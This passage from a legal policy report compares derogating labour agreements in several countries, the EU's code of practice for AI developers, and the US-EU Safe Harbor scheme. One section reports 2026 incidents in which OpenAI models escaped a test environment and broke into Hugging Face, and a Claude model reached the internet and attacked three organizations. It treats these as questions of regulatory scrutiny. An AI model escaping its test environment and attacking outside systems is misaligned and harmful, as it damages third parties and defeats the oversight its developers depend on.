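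A few weeks after the banking agreement was published, Spain passed a law with broader information rights. The law is best known for presuming that delivery riders are employees, but it also entitles works councils in every industry to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or jobs, whether or not a human is involved. The agreement could not reduce that right, so its information clause now adds little. The agreement's right to human intervention resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but a union can enforce it as a term of the contract.

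In December 2021, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with CCOO and UGT, Spain's two large union confederations. It treats riders as employees, which the Deliveroo and Uber agreements did not. On algorithms, it repeats the new statutory right to information and adds a joint committee to receive that information, a commitment to human supervision, and a ban on using data such as sex or nationality that could lead to violations of riders' fundamental rights. Discrimination law already prohibited much of what the ban covers.

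The committee is the main improvement, because it gives riders a regular place to question how the company assigns work. However, it has no veto, so Just Eat can change the software over its objections. Wray proposes adding to national law an independent body to resolve disputes over automated decisions, since if a platform wrongly suspends a worker for three days, going to court may cost more than the lost pay. A union could negotiate the same thing in a collective agreement, and neither Article 28 nor Article 26 would prevent this.

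## What happened when earlier labor agreements could go below the law?

In Germany, Italy and Australia, unions signed agreements that left some workers well below the legal standard, and the workers or rival unions had to challenge them in a court or tribunal. These cases involve two checks, and an agreement can pass one and fail the other. Representativeness is whether the union speaks for the workers it binds, and equivalence is whether the workers get something of similar value for what they give up.

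### Unions that spoke for few workers

Since the early 2000s, German law has entitled temporary agency workers to the same basic pay and conditions as comparable staff at the company where they work, but a collective agreement can set lower pay. An agency can also apply that agreement to non-union workers by putting a clause in their employment contracts. So an agency that wanted to pay less had to sign an agreement with a union, but that union could have very few members.

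The CGZP, an alliance of small Christian unions, signed the agreements. It had almost no members, in agency work or outside it, according to slides by the law professor Christiane Brors. According to a critical Bundestag paper, the alliance's "sham" agreements led to wages as low as about €4.80 an hour. Until 2015, Germany had no general minimum wage to limit how low these agreements could set pay.

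Two Berlin courts ruled against the Christian unions' alliance, the CGZP, in 2009, but the unions kept bargaining while the case was on appeal. On November 24, 2010, their federation's bulletin, CGB (2010), announced a new agency-work agreement with a 2 percent raise. Three weeks later, the Federal Labour Court held that the CGZP had no power to conclude collective agreements.

The court decided the case on a technical ground. According to GÖRG's *Decision of the Federal Labor Court* (2011), an umbrella organization can bargain only if it covers the same field as its member unions. The law firm Clifford Chance (2011) explains that the member unions could each bargain only for their own industries, while the CGZP had signed agreements for agency workers in all of them. The court therefore did not have to decide how many members a union needs. ZAAR (2011), a Munich research center on labor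 law, called the formal reasoning surprising.

Without a valid agreement, the agencies owed equal pay. Formally the ruling covered only the present and near future, but the alliance's charter had not changed on the decisive points since 2005. Social insurance bodies concluded that its earlier agreements were invalid too, and demanded contributions on the wages the agencies should have paid. Labor courts confirmed in 2012 that the alliance had never had the power to bargain. By then, workers who had missed the filing deadlines in their employment contracts had lost their claims.

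The legislature also limited what any agreement can do. Pay can no longer fall below a minimum hourly rate for agency work. An agreement cannot lower pay for agency workers who return to a company they left within the previous six months, so a company cannot dismiss its staff and take them back more cheaply through an agency. Since April 2017, an agreement can generally undercut equal pay only for the first nine months of an assignment.

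In Italy, only the "comparatively most representative" unions and employers' associations can sign agreements that set self-employed delivery riders' pay in place of the statutory rules. Without such an agreement, companies may not pay riders by the delivery and must guarantee an hourly minimum based on contracts in similar industries.

In September 2020 Assodelivery, the food-delivery platforms' trade association, signed a national agreement with the union UGL Rider. It ran for three years from November 3, 2020, according to ADAPT's *I casi che fanno discutere* (2022). In October Deliveroo told its riders by email that anyone who had not accepted the new terms by November 2 could no longer deliver for it. The rival unions estimated that this could end more than 8,000 contracts at once, and Deliveroo did not dispute the figure.

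Local branches of CGIL, one of Italy's three main union confederations, took Deliveroo to court in several cities. In June 2021 the Bologna labor court held that UGL Rider lacked the power to depart from the statute (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). The judge noted that the statute refers to "organizations" in the plural, so a single union is enough only if it has a large majority. He ordered Deliveroo to stop applying the agreement and to take back a rider it had dropped for refusing to sign.

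A Florence judge had dismissed a similar case that February, on the ground that the special procedure against anti-union conduct did not cover riders. In November the Tribunale di Firenze (2021) reversed that decision. It held that Deliveroo, which relied on the agreement, had to prove that UGL was representative, and that it had failed to do so. The judge also concluded that UGL was close to the employers, citing five signs:

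- UGL had negotiated privately while the Labor Ministry was holding talks with the larger unions.
- It had not consulted riders about the terms.
- It had never brought a dispute on a rider's behalf, before or after signing.
- The agreement largely reproduced Deliveroo's own contracts, apart from supplements for night and holiday work.
- Talks with the other unions had stalled, leaving UGL's representatives as the only ones with paid leave and €70 per meeting.

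The fourth sign is a poor bargain, which judges can use as evidence that the union was not independent, even if the statutory test covers only who signed the deal.

UGL's national secretary, Vincenzo Abbrescia, by contrast, wrote in Il Diario del Lavoro that the agreement was a historic achievement because it was the first national agreement in Europe to give self-employed platform workers enforceable rights. ADAPT, a labor research association, argued that the constitution protects freedom to bargain and that critics should start with what the agreement provides. But the ETUC, the European confederation of unions, noted in a summary that the agreement's standards were lower than those in the logistics industry's contract.

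The Florence order applied only in that court's district, and low pay persisted. In February 2026 Milan prosecutors placed Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, under judicial supervision for alleged labor exploitation. Riders earned an average of €2.50 per delivery, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Glovo later agreed to pay at least €14 an hour, compared with €10 in the sector's national contract, according to Reuters' *Glovo's Italian arm to pay workers 40% more in deal with prosecutors*. UGL had accepted the €10 rate in 2020.

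Even the new €14 rate is hard to compare with an ordinary wage. In August 2026 the prosecutor argued that about 30 percent of riders' work was still unpaid, because the company counted only the time spent on each delivery. If so, the rate comes to €9.80 for each hour a rider is available. Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026) also quotes the prosecutor calling the pay algorithm "completely opaque".

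On September 21 a judge refused to make Glovo hire its riders as employees. NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* reports his view that prosecutors should only secure minimum pay and leave the type of contract alone.

Who may sign a collective agreement now matters for algorithms as well as pay. On October 28, 2026, Italy's government approved a decree implementing the Platform Work Directive. The decree makes collective bargaining the main way to put workers' rights over algorithmic management into effect, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme digitali regolate dalla contrattazione collettiva*. Italian employers and the larger unions are trying to shut out "pirate contracts", which minor unions sign on poor terms. Petroni (2026) reports in *Salari e contratti pirata, sindacati e imprese riscrivono le regole del lavoro* that the employers and larger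 unions signed a draft framework agreement that November.

### Representative unions that accepted less

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered an agreement with a much larger union in *CM v TimePartner Personalmanagement GmbH* (2022). CM, an agency worker on a fixed-term contract, filled orders for a German retailer from January to April 2017. She earned €9.23 an hour, while comparable retail staff earned €13.64. Her lower rate came from an agreement with Germany's main union confederation, and she belonged to one of its member unions. She sued for the difference, €1,296.72 for about 294 hours of work.

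Under the EU directive on agency work, agreements may depart from equal treatment if they respect workers' "overall protection", the phrase that Article 28 of the Platform Work Directive also uses. The Court held that an agreement meets this condition only if it gives workers advantages that compensate for what they lose. A national court has to make the comparison in three steps:

1. It establishes the pay and conditions that the worker would have had as a direct employee in the same job.
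2. It compares them with what the worker gets under the collective agreement.
3. It decides whether the advantages in the agreement offset the difference.

The advantages must concern pay or working time, including breaks, rest and holidays. A free training course could not make up for lower wages. Workers on fixed-term contracts need a substantial advantage, because they may rarely get paid between assignments. The Court accepted that unions and employers have broad discretion when they bargain, but held that judges must be able to review the agreements they reach.

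The Federal Labour Court still rejected CM's claim on May 31, 2023, finding that the agreement complied with the directive, according to IOE's *Germany*, a summary from the International Organisation of Employers. The judges relied mainly on the pay that agency workers continue to receive between assignments. At CM's rate, it would take about 140 hours of paid idle time, or four 35-hour weeks, to make up €1,296.72. Few people have that much idle time in a four-month job. The guarantee also insures workers against having no income, so it has some value even to those who never use it. But German law already requires agencies to pay between assignments, so it is odd to count that pay as compensation for a concession.

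It is also puzzling that a strong union signed at all, because without an agreement the law would have given CM the full €13.64. One explanation is that an industry-wide scale helps agency workers at companies that pay their own staff badly, where equal pay is worth little. The CGZP had also given agencies a cheaper alternative for years, which weakened any union that asked for more.

In Australia, awards set minimum pay and conditions for each industry. A company can replace an award with its own agreement only if the workplace tribunal first finds that workers would be "better off overall". The test applies to each current and prospective employee, so gains for most of the staff cannot make up for losses to a few.

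In 2015 the tribunal approved an agreement between the supermarket chain Coles and the SDA, the main union for shop workers. Staff got a higher basic wage than the retail award provided but lower penalty rates, the extra pay for evenings and weekends. Duncan Hart, a Coles employee, appealed, as did the meat workers' union. Hart worked 13.5 paid hours a week in September 2015, all in the evening or on Sunday:

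| Hart's weekly shifts | Paid hours | Under the award | Under the Coles agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday and Friday, 7pm to 11pm | 8 | 125% of $18.52 = $185.20 | 100% of $20.97 = $167.76 |
| Sunday, noon to 6pm | 5.5 | 200% of $18.52 = $203.72 | 150% of $20.97 = $173.00 |
| Total | 13.5 | $388.92 | $340.76 |

The two basic wages in the table are derived from the rosters, penalty rates and yearly losses in Fair Work Commission (2016). Hart lost about $48 a week, or $2,504 a year. On his earlier roster, with one weekday shift and a short Sunday shift, he lost only $142 a year. Someone who worked the same 13.5 hours on weekday mornings would have gained about $33 a week. Seven other employees considered in the appeal lost between $782 and $3,506 a year. An accountant engaged by Coles produced these figures, so the size of the wage loss was hardly in dispute.

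Coles argued that other benefits made up for the lost pay. One of its experts valued four of them, including more control over hours and support for victims of domestic violence, at up to $7,238 a year per person. On her figures, two of the seven employees would still have lost money unless further benefits covered the difference. The Commission found the values excessive. It also gave little weight to benefits such as leave for blood donors and military reservists, because Coles had no evidence of how many staff used them. The longer rest break was a mixed benefit, because the award gave a break to employees on four-hour shifts and the agreement did not.

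The Commission invited Coles to promise extra pay to the workers who lost out. *Coles rebuffs Fair Work call for penalty rates* (Hart, 2016), written by Coles's former opponent, describes how the company declined. A later Fair Work Commission decision confirms that the approval was quashed. Coles staff went back to an agreement from 2011, so winning the appeal did not give Hart the award rates.

Parliament loosened the test in 2022. The Commission must now consider only reasonably foreseeable working patterns, and give primary weight to any view the employer and the unions share on whether an agreement passes. Coles and the SDA shared the view that their agreement passed.

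### A derogation that worked in Sweden

Swedish unions have the same freedom as German ones over agency pay, but have used it differently. The main agreement for blue-collar agency workers gives them the average earnings of comparable staff at the company where they are placed, and a guaranteed wage between assignments. This departs from the directive's standard, which is what each worker would have earned as a direct employee. Some workers may get slightly less than that and others slightly more, but the agency does not have to work out a hypothetical wage for every placement.

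Sweden's Working Hours Act also lets collective agreements replace most of its rules, so hospitals and factories can arrange shifts that the Act would not otherwise allow. An agreement is void where it gives workers less than the EU's Working Time Directive requires, so it cannot remove the directive's minimum daily rest.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the legal design. About seven in ten Swedish employees belong to a union, and about nine in ten work under a collective agreement. A Swedish union can refuse a bad deal and call a strike, which an alliance with almost no members could not do. A country that copied Sweden's statutes without having strong unions might get results like Germany's.

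### Comparing protections that have no price

The parcel drivers' union might want to replace the manager's review of dismissals, the notice that software was involved, or access to the data behind a score. American unions usually need majority support before they can bargain, so they often pass the first check. The second check is harder, and SB 947's condition of "protection from algorithmic management" does not specify a comparison.

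The Commission's method in Coles, multiplying hours by rates, would not work well here because the value of human review depends on how often the software is wrong. In the earlier example, a 1 in 100 chance of wrongful dismissal made review worth $300 a year to a driver, or 15 cents an hour over 2,000 hours. If the real chance is 1 in 600, review is worth less than 3 cents an hour. The union usually will not know the error rate, though the company may.

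Suppose the company offers a raise of 20 cents an hour in exchange for dropping review. Every driver is better off on average, so the deal might pass a test based only on expected value. But the one driver in a hundred who is wrongly dismissed loses $30,000 and has received at most $400. At Coles, the roster showed who would lose, but here nobody knows in advance, so no driver like Duncan Hart can come forward with a payslip before the agreement takes effect.

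The tribunal was cautious about benefits that few people use and gave them little value. This protected Coles workers, because Coles was offering them such benefits. If the drivers give up a rarely used protection, the same caution would work against them, because it would give little value to what they lost.

*TimePartner* suggests a better approach, which is to require compensation of the same kind. A court would then ask whether the agreement does the same job as the protection it replaces:

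| Protection | What it does for the driver | What might replace it | What the court would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Stops a wrongful dismissal before the driver loses pay | A fast joint panel that can award back pay | How many drivers appeal, and how many win |
| Notice | Tells the driver that software was involved, in time to object | Notice to the union before each dismissal | How often the union contacts the driver in time |
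| Data access | Lets the driver check the score | Access for an analyst who works for the union | Whether the analyst can reproduce the score |

This avoids assigning a value to each protection, but a court still needs evidence. Suppose the software wrongly recommends dismissing 100 drivers in a year, and managers who read the files stop 40 of those dismissals. The union replaces this review with a joint panel that reverses 80 percent of the wrongful dismissals it hears, with back pay. The panel reinstates 80 drivers if all 100 appeal, but only 24 if 30 appeal, which leaves the drivers worse off than they were with the managers. The panel does better only if more than half of them appeal, and a court can't tell from the wording of the agreement whether they will.

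A single test before the agreement starts would have to rely on a guess at that number, while a test a year later could use the panel's records. It therefore makes sense to approve this kind of agreement for a limited period and require the company to publish the results before renewing it. Under the Florence approach, a company relying on an agreement had to prove that the union was representative. If it also had to prove equivalence, a company that kept no records would lose the benefit of the agreement.

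Data access differs from human review and notice because it provides the evidence for judging them. The Milan prosecutor could question Glovo's new hourly rate only after experts had analyzed about a month of the company's trial of the rate, and he still could not see how the algorithm set pay. If the drivers' union gave up access to the data, it could no longer tell whether the panel was working or whether the raise was a fair exchange. A legislature that wants to let unions replace human review or notice therefore has good reason to make data access a minimum that agreements cannot go below, as the Platform Work Directive does.

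## What does an AI developer gain by signing the EU code of practice?

A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act, and it can expect fewer questions from the regulator. Unlike Germany's agency-work agreements, which reduced employers' obligations, the code cannot reduce a developer's legal duties. It can weaken protection only indirectly, if the regulator checks a signatory against the code and misses something that the Act requires.

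### From broad duties to a signature

The code covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Under Article 53 of the Act, a company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to test them, assess and mitigate the large-scale risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

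Article 55 states these duties in four short points. A developer cannot tell from the words "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" which risks to test for, or how much risk is too much. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. It requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, to encourage these codes.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 participants commented, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Article 56 of the AI Act gives model developers a more direct role than civil society and academia. The AI Office may invite developers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society and academia "may support the process", according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act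 by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Commission published the final version of the code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the statutory deadline. The chapters on transparency and copyright add detail to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security adds detail to Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk. On August 1 the Commission and the AI Board, where each member state has a seat, found the code adequate. According to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, there were about 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed.

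### What the signature changes

Articles 53 and 55 let a developer rely on the code "to demonstrate compliance". The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that if a company signs, enforcement focuses on whether it keeps the code's commitments. It says a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way and explain why its measures are enough, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. That company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it does.

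Suppose two developers protect their models from theft in the same way, but only one has signed the code. When the AI Office asks about security, the signatory has to show that it did what the code describes. The other developer must first persuade the AI Office that its method is adequate, and then show that it followed the method.

The Commission also promised that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. Signing may help later too, because Article 101 of the Act tells the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, though it does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that tried hard to keep its commitments could hope for a lower fine, but the Commission might count ignored commitments against a company.

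Relying on the code is weaker than following a harmonized standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Article 40 attaches a presumption of conformity to those standards. The three positions compare like this:

| What the developer relies on | Where the Commission starts |
|---|---|
| Harmonized standard | Presumes compliance on the points the standard covers, and has to show the contrary |
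| Code of practice | Checks whether the developer kept its commitments, which is evidence of compliance |
| The developer's own measures | Expects the developer to explain why they are adequate |

The preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and says they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Unlike a safe harbor, the code also does not shield a signatory from liability. Some guides overstate the benefit of signing. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update*, for example, describes it as a "presumption of compliance" and likens the code to an American safe harbor.

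The difference may matter less in practice, because the Commission has declared the code adequate and would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed it faithfully. The company could also argue in court that it had legitimately relied on the Commission's assessment. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company knew about a danger that the code did not address, since Article 55 would still require the company to deal with it.

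The code is also a stopgap, which developers may rely on only "until a harmonised standard is published". The European standards bodies are already late with the standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, so the code may be needed for some time.

### What the signature leaves in place

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the duties had already applied for a year, during which the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Signing the code changes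 neither the maximum fine nor the August 2027 compliance deadline for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, refusing information or access, or ignoring a corrective measure, but breaking a commitment in the code is not an offense in itself. If a signatory misses a deadline that appears only in the code, the Commission has to show that the delay also breached the Act. The missed deadline would be good evidence, but the company could contest it.

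A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each updated version. A company that dislikes a stricter update can therefore decline it. Its only loss would be having to show compliance by other means.

### Signing one chapter, or none

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, because a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the code on that subject. In a public statement, xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach. It could make that choice cheaply, since the Commission did not require companies to accept the parts they disliked in order to get credit for the rest.

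Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and claiming that the code went far beyond the Act. If the code does go that far, refusing makes sense, because a company can comply with the Act by doing less than the code requires. But the company has to convince the AI Office that its alternative is enough, and the AI Office will probably start from the code when it judges that alternative. Wharton's guide predicts that regulators and courts will measure non-signatories against the code. The code may therefore influence companies that never agreed to it.

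Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

### Reporting an incident "without undue delay"

The code's commitment on serious incidents shows how its wording differs from the law's. Article 55 requires developers to keep track of serious incidents and to report relevant information about them "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property. The code sets deadlines for a first report, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

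| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the escape or theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

If the incident is unresolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

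The code defines a serious incident much more precisely than the Act does, and in one respect more strictly. A serious cybersecurity breach counts on its own under the code, whereas the Act's definition doesn't list breaches and covers them only if they lead to one of the harms it does list.

The code can also be weaker than the Act. Suppose a company learns on Monday that its model contributed to a death and has all the facts by Tuesday. Waiting until the following Wednesday to report it looks like undue delay under the Act. But the company has still kept its commitment under the code, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether companies keep their commitments. The code's deadlines also allow for exceptional circumstances. They run from when the company discovers the problem, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that finds the problem at once.

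### What changed between the drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Three changes stand out.

The code's second draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory with a powerful model had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission, as did civil society groups, and the final version partly reversed the change. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also have a process for identifying other risks that takes fundamental rights into account. A company can therefore still leave out discrimination if it concludes that discrimination isn't a systemic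 risk of its model.

The final code is stricter on testing than Article 55, which requires developers to test their models but lets them do it themselves. The code requires outside evaluators, but it excuses a company whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or that searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could matter a good deal, since Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* says that qualified evaluators are scarce and have no agreed standards. Google's Walker objected to the drafts' demands for outside testing in February 2025, and Meta criticized the drafts as unworkable.

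On copyright, the March draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to check whether data they obtained from others was collected in line with website owners' instructions to crawlers. The final text drops this. A company that runs its own crawler has to respect those instructions, but one that buys a ready-made data set makes no specific promise about how the seller collected it.

These changes are hard to trace to particular companies because most written comments on the drafts were not public. According to Wharton's guide, privacy advocates and civil society groups were concerned that lobbying by American technology firms and European industry had weakened the protections on transparency and copyright. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had workshops with the drafters that other participants could not attend.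 The changes are consistent with industry capture, but the companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta found the final code too strict to sign.

### What the 2026 amendments removed

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, deleted that power. The official reason was that a code with so little legal effect did not strictly need formal approval. The general-purpose code had already been operating without it, based on the adequacy assessment.

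The Act never explained what "general validity" would have meant. The GDPR uses the same phrase for codes of conduct, where it makes a code usable throughout the EU without binding companies that have not joined. If the Act meant the same, little is lost. On a broader reading, the Commission could have made the code binding on all companies, but that was hard to reconcile with Article 53, which lets companies comply by other means.

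The amendment also made the Commission responsible for assessing codes, which the AI Office and the Board previously did together. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so member states now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it. The Commission must still publish its assessment and monitor whether the code achieves its aims.

Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. The preamble makes clear that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is sufficient, but it cites Article 54(2) (which covers companies' EU representatives), evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).

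The Commission kept one stronger power. Under Article 56(9), it may write binding common rules for everyone if no code was ready by August 2, 2025, or if it finds the code inadequate. To replace the existing code with such rules, it would therefore have to find the code inadequate. It is unclear whether it still could, because the provision opens with the 2025 date and a company could argue that the power expired then. The Commission could answer that its duty to keep monitoring the code would mean little if it could not act on a bad result.

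### Two signatories under scrutiny

The first serious test came from incidents at two companies that had signed the code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations.

On July 31 the Commission confirmed that it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The same day, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered OpenAI's account of how its work matched the code. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security,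 outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has found that either company broke the law.

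Signing evidently does not prevent regulatory scrutiny after a serious incident. It is less clear whether signing affected how the Commission treated the two companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told an expert panel that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that the AI Office chose them by risk. Signing also did not guarantee that companies cooperated to a similar degree. Before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI volunteered access to a model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not reached the point of offering access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

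### Does the Act cover testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defense that doesn't depend on the code. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw models escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his view and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

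Article 2(8) has no exception for accidents, which weakens the comparison. Its exception for "testing in real world conditions" does not fit a model that attacked real companies, because the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these attacks.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which obliges developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model. That word would add little if the Act did not apply before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission also considers the duties to apply throughout a model's life, starting with the large pre-training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

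That argument works best for a model that the company later sells. OpenAI's report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models that companies never release may fall under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had already identified four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, and tested them against the research exemptions. The exemption in Article 2(6) covers only models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A company that also uses its research model to write code for commercial products would struggle to meet that condition, but it could fall back on Article 2(8), which has no such limit.

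The code's safety commitments cover a model's whole life, including development before release, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to manage risks during testing. The five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks would apply to both incidents. If Article 2(8) covers the tests, either company could have broken its promise to manage risks without breaking the law, and the Commission could not fine it, so the code would be no more enforceable for internal testing than an industry pledge.

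Whichever reading wins, people harmed by such an incident cannot sue under the code. A nonprofit suing OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in relies on California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

### Is the code good protection?

The best argument for the code is that it adds detail while leaving the law in place. It sets a deadline in days where the Act says "without undue delay", requires outside testing that the Act does not, and gives the AI Office specific commitments to check. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55. A poor code would at worst give the regulator a poor checklist, whereas the union waiver in SB 947 removes the statutory rules altogether.

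A poor checklist could still do damage, because the AI Office cannot check everything. It had about 140 staff before its powers began, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An office of that size will seldom look beyond the commitments when a signatory seems to be keeping them. Some commitments also leave the hardest judgment to the signatory, which writes its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, so the AI Office may end up checking whether a company met its own standard.

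The incident commitment has a similar weakness, since it depends on companies to report themselves. In October 2026 the Commission convened its panel of independent experts for a special meeting on loss of control. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts worried many incidents might go unreported, given the labs' inadequate security and safety practices. The AI Office can learn of some of these incidents through a confidential channel where people who work with AI developers can report violations, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes. New rules in force since August 10 also govern how the Commission gets access to a model and appoints outside experts to evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

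Whether the code protects the public therefore depends heavily on how often the AI Office uses those powers on companies that have signed. If the office evaluates a few signatories' models each year without waiting for an incident, the code will save it time and let it ask better questions. If the office only reads the reports that signatories send, a developer could gain the Commission's trust by signing and keep that trust by writing good reports.

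## Do safe harbors for following a standard protect anyone?

A safe harbor for following a standard protects people only if someone checks that the company follows the standard. Checking matters more here than for the EU's code of practice for AI developers, because a safe harbor can defeat a claim by someone the company has harmed. Privacy regulators have run schemes like this since 2000, and for long periods hardly anyone checked whether companies complied.

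### The US-EU Safe Harbor

A 1995 EU directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection. The United States had no general privacy law, so in 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise called Safe Harbor, under which American companies could receive Europeans' data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Schrems* (2015), a company joined by sending the US Department of Commerce a letter, signed by a corporate officer, that described its privacy policy and named an independent body to hear complaints. The department then put the company on a public list and expected a new letter every year.

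Under this system of self-certification, the company could verify its own compliance, and nobody inspected it before it joined. If it broke its promises, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, could bring a case against it for deceiving the public.

For *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the whole membership list and found 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members, because the list included duplicates, defunct companies and companies that had not renewed. Galexia tested them on just one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints, and only 348 organizations passed. Many of the others had no public privacy policy or did not tell consumers where to complain. Another 206 organizations falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and private certification schemes vouched for the membership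 of 36 of them.

Some members named the American Arbitration Association as their complaints body, which few consumers could afford. Its arbitrators charged at least $120 an hour with a four-hour minimum, plus a $950 fee, so a consumer who had to bear the whole cost would have paid at least $1,430 to complain about a misused email address.

The FTC brought six cases over false claims of membership in 2009, all against small companies, and imposed no sanctions. Chris Connolly, who wrote up the Galexia study, gave the European Parliament new figures in *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly 2013). He counted 427 false claims, about one for every seven claims of membership, and noted that the proportion had been that high for years. The share of members with a public privacy policy had risen to over 90 percent, but more than 30 percent of members still did not tell consumers who would handle a complaint.

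A false claim of membership is about the easiest breach to detect, since anyone can compare a website with a public list. If the authorities took no action on hundreds of these claims, they probably caught few companies that misused data in private.

Safe Harbor ended for a different reason. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data regulator in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because the Commission had already found that Safe Harbor gave adequate protection. On October 6, 2015, the Court of Justice invalidated the Commission's decision. It said the Commission had examined only the scheme and should have asked whether American law protected Europeans' data about as well as EU law did. Safe Harbor bound its member companies but not the US government, and members had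 to disregard its principles wherever they conflicted with national security requirements. Europeans also had no way to challenge the surveillance in court.

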